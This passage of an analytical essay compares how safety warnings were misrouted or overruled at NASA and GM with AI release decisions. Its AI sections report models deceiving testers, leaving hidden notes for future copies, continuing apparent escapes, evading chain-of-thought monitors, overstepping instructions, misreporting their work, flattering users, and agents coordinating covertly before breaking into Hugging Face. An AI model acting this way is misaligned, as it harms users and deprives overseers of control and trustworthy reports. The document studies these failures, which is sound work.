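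On the morning of January 22, Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, about the calls to the military. Ham asked several senior colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for images, and they said no. She did not ask the engineers who were analyzing the impact, and has said publicly that she did not know they wanted pictures. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

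Rocha's team took the withdrawal as a refusal of its own request, although the withdrawal was partly a response to Hale's request. A manager had told the team's other leader that only a "mandatory need" would justify images, and most members could not say what that meant. To prove the need, they would have had to show that the damage was serious, which they could not do without images. Rocha wrote an email describing the decision as "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his managers. The next day, a Mission Control representative offered to pursue the request through her own channels. Rocha declined because he expected the managers to refuse again.

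Without photographs, the team relied on a computer model that engineers had calibrated with debris of up to 3 cubic inches, while the foam measured about 1,200. The model predicted a hole deeper than the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the model usually exaggerated damage. At 7 a.m. on January 24, they reported that they had found no threat to the flight but that their analysis was very uncertain. An hour later, the manager who had heard this briefing summarized it for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but Ham asked only whether the damage would mean replacing tiles after landing. The minutes of the meeting did not mention the foam. Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

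Unlike Thiokol's engineers, Rocha's team never reached the correct conclusion about the danger. The foam had broken through the hard front edge of the wing, but the team worked mainly on the tiles. The team correctly found that it could not judge the damage without a photograph, but that finding was misrouted. It was also partly overruled. Notes obtained by the board record Ham as saying that NASA could do nothing about any damage it saw.

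The photograph's value to the crew depends on whether Ham was right. Before the final report, the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome, Furniss reported in the aviation magazine Flight International. A NASA study after the accident suggested that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have rescued the crew if managers had known of severe damage by about the seventh day of the flight, January 22, which was also the day NASA withdrew the request for images. If the study is right, images taken much later would have come too late for that rescue.

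### A launch date a year away

Columbia's managers were also working toward a deadline unrelated to its flight. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004, to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. Meeting that deadline required ten launches in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date, and by December 2002 the schedule had no slack left.

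In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster on another shuttle. NASA classed the event as less serious than earlier losses from that area and set a deadline for explaining it that fell after the next launch. It later moved the deadline past Columbia's launch too. Ham attended the review that accepted the argument for continuing to fly. During Columbia's mission she reread that argument and called it "lousy", but her concern was the next flight, about a month away. If NASA had decided that foam was dangerous, it would have had to delay that flight and possibly the launch of Node 2.

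Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure to meet the date for a later shuttle launch, while employees said there was. The board believed the employees, but concluded only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam strikes. An AI company could face the same pressure when a finding about one model threatens the launch date of the next.

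### General Motors: one defect in several departments

General Motors, which had no launch to stop, could have recalled its cars on any day for more than a decade. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned so easily that a knee or a heavy key ring could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This cut the engine and could also disable the airbags. Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM had hired to investigate, described in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) how the company had missed the connection between the switch and the airbags.

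In 2002, the engineer responsible for the ignition switch approved it although it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. By 2005, customers, journalists and GM engineers had all reported cars stalling. Committees treated this as an inconvenience because drivers could still steer and brake, and GM sent dealers a bulletin about heavy key rings. In 2006, the engineer approved a stiffer switch but kept the old part number, which later misled colleagues trying to work out why the problem affected only older cars.

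In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash linked the airbags' failure to the switch's position. GM had his report in its files, but the people looking into the airbags did not use it. In 2013 an expert for a family suing GM compared old and new switches and discovered the change. The recall began in February 2014 and eventually covered 2.6 million cars. GM counted at least 13 deaths.

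GM's switch designer knew that the switch was weak, the committees knew about the stalling, and other staff knew that airbags had failed to inflate. Anyone who connected these facts would have seen a deadly defect. GM had a review committee of engineers from different parts of the vehicle who were supposed to notice when a problem in one part affected another. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes the finding that the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees", and says Valukas struggled to identify anyone who had made a decision. Insurance Journal (2014) adds that lawyers failed to act on warnings that GM could face punitive damages, and that top officials knew few details.

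On this account, GM misrouted the finding for years, and more people died during the delay. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputed this account in a letter to Valukas. It said that he had left out documents showing that GM's top managers regarded engine stalling as a safety defect, and that death and injury reports had revealed the problem as early as 2004. If the group is right, GM also overruled or ignored the finding. Valukas chaired a law firm that worked for GM, which is a reason to treat his conclusions about GM's leaders with some caution.

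### Whether managers knew what they were risking

One explanation for the overruled warnings is that managers knowingly traded safety for schedule. The Rogers Commission came close to this view of Challenger. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the commission's view was that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Mulloy accepted that he might have said something about having to wait until April to launch, but said the quotation was taken out of context.

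In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and habits and had not set out to gamble with the crew's lives. Over several years, shuttles kept returning safely with damaged seals, and engineers and managers came to regard the damage as normal. She called this the normalization of deviance.

The engineering record supports much of her account. In 1984, NASA approved a flight because it calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had held in a test, a margin of about 5%. In 1985, a ring in another type of joint lost 0.171 inches, far more than the predicted maximum. Thiokol and Marshall blamed the leak test used on that joint, changed the test, and went on flying. Mulloy agreed when a member of the Rogers Commission suggested that the limits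 had risen along with the damage. Thiokol's engineers took part in this too, and Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying at temperatures the shuttle had already experienced.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applies Vaughan's term to both Challenger and Columbia. NASA's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed any debris, but over 113 missions managers came to treat foam damage as routine maintenance. They made much the same mistake as the participants in the near-miss experiments, who counted a lucky escape as a success.

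Vaughan's account is less convincing on why some information about the seals did not reach senior officials. NASA's rules required Mulloy's launch constraint to be reported to higher levels, and Aldrich testified that some discussions of the seals had bypassed his office, contrary to the documented reporting channels. People who follow the rules do not usually leave such gaps, though they may if they no longer think a problem is serious.

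The two explanations can also both be partly true. A NASA employee told the Columbia board that schedule pressure probably affects decisions subconsciously, even when people don't want it to. Such pressure could push many small judgments in the same direction without anyone making a deliberate trade. DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report* recounts that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said Valukas had found no evidence of any employee trading safety against cost. Even so, cost could still have influenced the outcome.

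The explanations call for different remedies. Punishment may deter a manager who knowingly takes a risk, but it does little to deter one who believes there is no risk. That manager needs a challenge from someone outside the routine, such as the independent technical authority that NASA later set up.

### Judging a warning after the accident

Investigators know the outcome, and this affects how they judge what came before it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how the war had ended, but gave each group a different ending. People who had read an ending thought it had been more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They also thought the facts pointing to it were more relevant. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it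 is closely related to the curse of knowledge.

Boisjoly's memo of July 1985 now looks like the most important document in the Challenger case, but at the time it was one memo among many, and Thiokol was still telling NASA that it was safe to fly. Hindsight can't have influenced the memo or Rocha's unsent email, since both men wrote before the accidents, but it can make those documents seem to have stood out more clearly than they did.

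Hindsight can also influence witnesses. The launch director told the Rogers Commission that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree recommendation. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known how strongly Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Few people would say anything else after seven deaths. Yet Lucas also testified that he had heard on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had initially recommended waiting for 53 degrees. Thiokol had since signed a recommendation to fly, so he did not pass this on. Aldrich and Moore might have accepted that signature too. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that fully informed officials would have launched. That is plausible, but the officials' testimony is weak evidence for it.

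The choice of cases causes a separate problem, and the Challenger managers made a similar mistake. On the night before the launch, they looked only at flights with damaged O-rings. Those flights took place at 53°F to 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter. The Rogers Commission also included the flights without damage and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

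Accident inquiries leave out the uneventful cases in the same way. Suppose an agency receives 200 warnings against launching, of which 10 are right. Managers stop for 8 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones. So 95% of the warnings are wrong, and managers act on 80% of the right ones. They launch despite the other two right warnings, both launches end in accidents, and each inquiry finds that managers ignored a correct warning. Someone who reads only those two reports might conclude that warnings are usually right and that managers don't listen. Stopping for every warning would have prevented both accidents but caused 130 more needless delays.

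The Challenger inquiry did record one warning about a hazard that did not cause the accident. On the morning of the launch, engineers at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad might break loose and hit it. Rocco Petrone, a Rockwell executive in California, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA knew that Rockwell thought it was unsafe to launch. At the 9 a.m. meeting, the managers said that Rockwell could not assure NASA that it was safe, and NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as an objection. The commission called Rockwell's advice ambiguous and the decision to launch with so much ice questionable, but found that ice had not caused the accident.

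If Challenger had landed safely, few people would have heard of the ice or the O-rings. Petrone's instruction might now be as famous as Boisjoly's memo if ice had destroyed the shuttle.

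## AI releases in which a warning failed or succeeded

Nobody has investigated an AI release as thoroughly as the Rogers Commission investigated Challenger. Most of what outsiders know about release decisions comes from the companies' own publications and from employees who talk to journalists. For several releases, these sources are enough to work out what someone found, what the company had already committed to, and what it did next.

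### A test in India and a launch party

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint safety board that had to approve new models before deployment. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4, then confirmed his account.

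It is not known whether the board would have found a problem. The failure came earlier than in most of the cases so far, because the decision to start the test was made without the people who should have judged it.

OpenAI ran its safety tests on GPT-4o quickly before releasing the model in May 2024. The company had promised the White House the year before that it would test new models rigorously, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal. But some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new procedure for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes an anonymous source as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

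OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4o took a week. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports that a representative of the team that ran them called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach. In Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, a company spokesman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said OpenAI had not cut corners.

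A party is easy to cancel, so the invitations committed OpenAI to very little, but they suggest that its leaders expected the tests to find nothing serious enough to stop the launch. If the leaders would have launched on that date whatever the tests found, a second week of testing would not have changed the decision.

A safety finding about GPT-4o may also have come too late. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024, citing people familiar with the project, that an analysis after the launch had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. But in its August 2024 safety report, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, a level its rules permitted. Either the staff had fixed the problem by then or the first analysis had overstated it.

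### The overly agreeable update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It agreed with users too readily, flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer explanation on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company admitted that some of its testers had sensed a problem before the launch.

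The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of users' feedback, stored memories and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal (a score that steers the model's training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

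OpenAI also tested the combined model. The automated tests mostly looked good, as did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company studied their ratings and habits. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions they called "vibe checks", and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off.

None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while. Some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. The release procedure had no test for sycophancy and did not yet include OpenAI's research on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. Similarly, the cities rarely adopted a successful message when they had no routine for sending it.

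OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few experts felt uneasy about it. The company released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear from users' reactions. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

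The testers' warning reached the decision-makers in time, but they overruled it because they treated users' approval as evidence against the testers' unease, even though people often like a model that agrees with them. Suppose there was a 20% chance beforehand that the update was seriously sycophantic. Suppose also that users would like 90% of sycophantic updates and 70% of sound ones, while testers would feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones. The users' approval would then raise the chance of serious sycophancy from 20% to 24%, and adding the testers' unease would raise it to 49%.

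These numbers are invented. The last two matter most because testers' unease would mean little if they also felt uneasy about most sound updates. OpenAI did not publish how often this unease had turned out to be wrong.

The launch was at least easy to reverse. OpenAI restored the old version in a day and broke no promises to customers, since it had not announced the update, which it expected to be subtle. In the earlier worked example, a company that can easily withdraw a product often does better to launch it and watch what happens. However, OpenAI could not undo anything a user had already done with ChatGPT's encouragement.

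OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. Until then, its tests for problems such as hallucination (making things up) and deception had mostly tracked progress and had not directly blocked launches. The company promised to treat these problems, along with a model's reliability and personality, as reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also added sycophancy tests and planned an early trial for volunteers. It did not specify how many uneasy testers would be enough to stop a launch, so executives still have to judge that case by case.

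### Advice against releasing an early Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a public report on the model's tests. It had hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to examine an early version. Apollo found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. The early version tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although these attempts would probably not have worked. Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised against deploying that version, either publicly or inside the company.

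Anthropic published this advice along with its reply. Its own staff had seen much the same behavior. It attributed most but not all of the problem to the model being far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, a flaw it had not yet fixed in that version. Anthropic was unsure how much real danger Apollo's tests showed, because most of them told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" and some used obviously fake company names. It still called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning".

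The company then worked on the flaw and released the finished model without results for it on Apollo's tests. Based on similar scenarios of its own, the company believed that the final version behaved roughly like other models already on the market. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called not bringing Apollo back "a strange choice", but added that other companies were far worse at admitting such risks.

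Apollo's warning came early enough for Anthropic to change the model, so it applied to a version that Anthropic never released. Anthropic's explanation of the flaw is plausible, and fixing the flaw may have solved most of the problem. Rerunning Apollo's tests would have checked the fix more directly than similar tests designed by Anthropic, and would probably have taken less work than the first round because the tests already existed.

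The effect of Apollo's advice is also hard to judge. If Anthropic's own staff had noticed the flaw and would have fixed it anyway, Apollo's finding made little difference to the release decision. It still gave the public a blunter description of the early model than a company might write about its own product.

Anthropic found another problem too late to do much about it. In some tests, the model received instructions and files that made it seem to have already escaped from Anthropic's servers, and it generally continued the escape. Ordinary training had done little to discourage this, and Anthropic added specific countermeasures only "very late in training", so the behavior largely remained in the released model. Anthropic knew this before the release and accepted the risk because it trusted its security to prevent a real escape and because models rarely began such attempts themselves.

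### What OpenAI paused because of Astra

OpenAI's response to the Astra finding in August 2026 is a clearer example of a warning that changed a company's plans. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases the conclusion that the model might have reached the Critical level on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, which showed large improvements in programming and hacking. The company's rules place a model at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

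OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer, not all because of the Astra finding. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including part of Astra's training. The pause after the Astra finding covered only work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, and OpenAI moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. It also delayed its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, until August 28.

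OpenAI used the time to gather better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it build an attack that took control of a computer when someone opened a file in a well-protected browser.

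OpenAI had also tested its safeguards by September 1, when it confirmed the Critical rating. Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, modeled on the July break-in, gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases, while Astra never did.

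OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing the finding. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI also went ahead with the release despite some unwelcome findings about Astra. OpenAI monitors its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act, to catch misbehavior. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to sabotage a task. OpenAI pointed out that testers had mostly told the model to evade monitoring in these experiments, and that Astra broke safety rules less often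 than Sol overall. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI still acted on one warning about Astra and accepted the risk described in another.

Outsiders cannot tell how long the finding delayed the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the launch timing as unclear, so OpenAI had no public date to miss, which probably made the delay easier. But OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the tighter security as a whole.

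OpenAI may have had other reasons to slow down. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause. Several safety leaders had already gone. Freedman also called the effort legitimate. The two explanations are compatible, since staff who threaten to leave can give an executive a reason to act on a finding she might otherwise overrule. Anthropic, by contrast, had argued days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary.

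### Other releases that companies held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model could be released as soon as October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

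GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond what a user had asked for, acting without permission, and gave misleading accounts of what it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that a model that doesn't give up when it meets an obstacle is more useful but harder to keep within its instructions. Astra was less lazy than earlier models but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions.

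OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds like a milder form of one of the faults that had held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than the canceled GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have become more tolerant of the fault. A published comparison of the two models on this test would help show which.

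In 2026, Anthropic also announced that it would not release Claude Mythos to the public because the model was too good at finding software flaws, but it released a version several months later, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. As in the other 2026 cases, the warning delayed the release and changed its terms but did not prevent it.

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's planned open model a week before it was due, without announcing any safety finding. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him as saying he wanted time for more safety tests. OpenAI released the model that August. Waiting makes most sense for irreversible releases like this one. The delay also shows that a company can postpone a publicly announced launch when it wants more evidence.

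### Late, misrouted or overruled

| Release | Warning or problem | Known commitments | What the company did | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | No approval from the safety board | Not public | Microsoft ran the test | Review bypassed, no known finding |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week of testing, and reportedly a worrying result after launch | Launch date, party invitations | OpenAI launched on time | Possibly late |
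| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers uneasy | None announced | OpenAI launched, then withdrew it | Overruled |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo advised against releasing an early version | Not public | Anthropic changed the model, then released it | In time, partly heeded |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Possible Critical hacking ability | No public date | OpenAI paused work, added safeguards, then released it | In time, heeded |
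| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Exceeded instructions, misreported its work | Reported plan for October | OpenAI canceled it and released a successor | In time, heeded |

These cases are weak evidence that coordination neglect is common in AI companies, although it may be. In the clearest failure, the warning was overruled rather than late. Only one case may involve a late finding about a whole release, and it depends on anonymous sources and an analysis that OpenAI's published rating seems to contradict.

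Companies heeded the warnings about Astra and Claude. The Astra finding matched a danger level that OpenAI had defined in advance, and the company's rules required stronger safeguards at that level. Apollo compared Claude with earlier models on the same tests. The testers of the April 2025 update, whose warning went unheeded, had only an impression, and the company had no rule for acting on it. This fits the theory that a finding is more likely to matter when someone has tied it to a decision beforehand.

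But timing could explain the difference just as well. OpenAI held back both Astra models after the July 2026 break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company had missed several warning signs before the break-in. Journalists, politicians and its own staff were all watching when it held the models back. The April 2025 testers might have had more success if they had reported the same vague impression in September 2026. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

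It is also rarely clear who decided, because OpenAI and Anthropic describe these decisions as the company's and do not name the person who made them. An outsider therefore cannot check whether the chief executive heard the April 2025 testers directly or read one line about them in a summary. If it was only a line in a summary, the failure would be partly a routing problem, even though the company as a whole overruled the warning.

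### What staff say about raising concerns

Interviews with staff can reveal problems that a company's account of a launch leaves out. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology company employees whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These employees struggled to get attention in workplaces organized around product launches. Their concerns were hard to express in the metrics their companies used to set goals, and frequent reorganizations cut them off from colleagues they relied on. As a result, individuals took a personal risk when they raised a concern, especially if they came from marginalized groups.

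OpenAI's 2025 testers had the same difficulty with metrics, since their concern was based on a feeling and the numbers were favorable. Reorganizations could cause warnings to go to the wrong people, because a tester whose contact in management leaves has to find a new one. However, Ali and colleagues interviewed people who had chosen to work on ethics, and a product manager at the same companies might have described these disputes differently. The study also predates most of the written release procedures that AI companies now use.

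By September 2026, employees were raising much broader concerns. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned over the dangers of AI, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." A New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, based on interviews with a dozen employees, describes similar discussions at OpenAI, Meta and Google. In the mum-effect experiments, people likewise shared bad news more readily with bystanders than with the person it concerned. But six of the employees said some staff were also asking top executives directly for a pause.

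The executives had heard the staff's warning and did not dispute that there was a danger. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. But the companies worried that agreeing among themselves to pause might break competition law, and that Chinese developers would overtake them.

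Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report in November on debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. In internal tests, these models had become hard to contain, and some hid their reasoning or made up a harmless version of it for the monitors. Employees feared that executives would put profit first. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

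An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson also rejected the idea that a model is safe as long as it stays inside the company. That objection, like METR's warnings about internal use, applies to a proposal then under discussion to reserve the most powerful models for internal use.

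Unlike a test result such as Apollo's, these warnings concern models that outsiders have not seen. The companies have not yet decided whether to release the models, so nobody can say whether the warnings have failed. Mills' article is good evidence that the disagreement exists but weak evidence of how many employees share the concern. It draws on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees have more reason than others to call a journalist.

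### Which cases become public

Leaks and company reports distort the record in different ways. Employees are most likely to leak when they think their employer ignored them, so leaks overrepresent overruled warnings and rushed tests. Companies prefer to describe warnings that they heeded. OpenAI did explain its April 2025 mistake in detail, but by then millions of people had seen the result. It would have had much less reason to write about overruling a warning if users could not see the flaw.

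Misrouted findings are probably the hardest to discover. An executive who never received a report does not know that she missed it, and the tester who wrote it may assume that she read it and disagreed. Only an official investigation uncovered the similar misunderstanding over the request for images of Columbia. So the table does not establish that AI companies overrule more findings than they misroute.

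The sample also depends on what companies publish and what their staff say publicly. Most of these cases come from OpenAI, which has released long explanations of its mistakes and has had many critical former employees. A company that publishes nothing and whose staff keep quiet would not appear in the table, so the number of OpenAI cases does not show that it handles warnings worse than Google, Meta or xAI.

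Announcing a delay can also be good publicity, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is telling investors how powerful the model is. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they announced their 2026 delays. However, a company gives up revenue while it waits. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted by KBC, called OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 a "welcome sign" but also wanted independent regulators to monitor and verify safety. A regulator with access to the test results and the dates on which executives received them could find warnings that neither the company nor its staff had made public.

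## OpenAI's missed signals before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

OpenAI has published many of the dates for this case that are missing from the other AI examples. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) left an OpenAI test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times before.

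The decision was whether to keep running tests, not whether to release a product. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. But as before a launch, a warning still had to get from the people who saw something odd to someone who could stop the activity. Pausing such tests can also delay a product, because OpenAI uses them to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. But it doesn't break customer contracts, so those contracts cannot explain why a warning failed here.

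Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, 2026.

| Date | Who had the information | What they saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An unnamed internal team | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | No response on record |
| June 27 | On-call responders | An alert, which they traced to a test | Let the test continue |
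| July 5–6 | Incident responders and their leaders | An unauthorized account controlling an internal service | Repaired the service |
| July 7 | The same people | No new warning on record | Resumed the tests |
| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as is known | The break-in went unnoticed | Let the tests continue |
| July 19 | Incident responders | An alert about unusual activity | Began stopping the tests |
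| July 20 | Incident responders | Evidence of a link to Hugging Face | Informed Hugging Face |

### What a team saw in May

In May and June, OpenAI began training several new research models. In many of the training exercises, the agents were not supposed to have internet access or any way to communicate with one another. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on one of OpenAI's internal services. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.

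*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting onto the internet. More precisely, some of its staff knew, and OpenAI has not said which team they were on, whether that team told anyone else, or whether it thought the matter important.

In May, while OpenAI was still training the model, the team could have told the security staff and the researchers in charge of the training, who could have paused it or closed off the internet access. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorized communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the model's training runs. Some training exercises had also rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a model trained while the message board and the internet access were available.

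By July, OpenAI could remove the message board but could not undo what the model had learned. The decision window was therefore closing throughout June, even though nobody had signed a contract or announced a date. The team could hardly have known this in May, because OpenAI discovered the trend only when it reviewed the training records after the break-in.

### An alert that responders traced to its source

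On June 27, a monitoring tool warned of suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

This warning did reach people who could investigate it, and they correctly identified the source of the activity. They could have recommended stopping the test, at least until someone had read the agents' messages. Their advice makes this closer to an overruled finding than a misrouted one, although they may not have known then what the other team had seen in May.

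OpenAI has not explained the advice. One plausible reason is that responders expected a hacking test to set off alerts. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so responders who traced an alert to the test may have felt that they had explained it. NASA's managers similarly came to see foam damage as routine. OpenAI has not published how many alerts the on-call staff handled that month or how many were harmless. If they had traced 50 similar alerts to tests and none had mattered, the advice would look much more reasonable.

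The test was more dangerous than it appeared from the alert. The day before, agents had gained administrator access to the internal service that hosted the message board, and they kept using that access until July 4. OpenAI does not say that the June 27 responders knew this.

### A repair without an explanation

Late on July 4, heavy activity by the agents knocked the service out, and responders repaired it quickly and thoroughly. They opened a security incident the next day and found an unauthorized account and other signs that someone or something had taken control. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given the agents control. A rebuilt version was online about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. On July 6, OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker.

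OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the message board and of the significance of the agents' communication. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", WIRED reported. But the team in May had seen the message board, as had the responders on June 27, eight days before the repair. WIRED asked why staff who knew about it had not told Stuckey and other leaders. A spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

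The hacking tests resumed on July 7, though the leaders could have kept them off until someone understood why the agents had taken over the service. The repair had closed one way out, but the agents still looked for others, and shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent reached the internet again. Later that day, agents set up a new message board.

The missing information could have made a difference if it had led the leaders to ask what the models were likely to do next. If they had treated the message board as one more software fault, they would have fixed it and restarted the tests anyway.

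Together, the three signs could have justified a pause even if none did alone. Suppose there was a 1% chance that agents in the tests were about to cause serious harm, and that each sign was five times as likely if they were. Suppose too that a pause would prevent the harm, and that the harm would be ten times as bad as a pause, so that pausing was worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeded 10%. A team that knew only its own sign would put the chance at about 5% and carry on. Someone who knew of two signs would put it at 20% and pause, and with all three they would put it at 56%.

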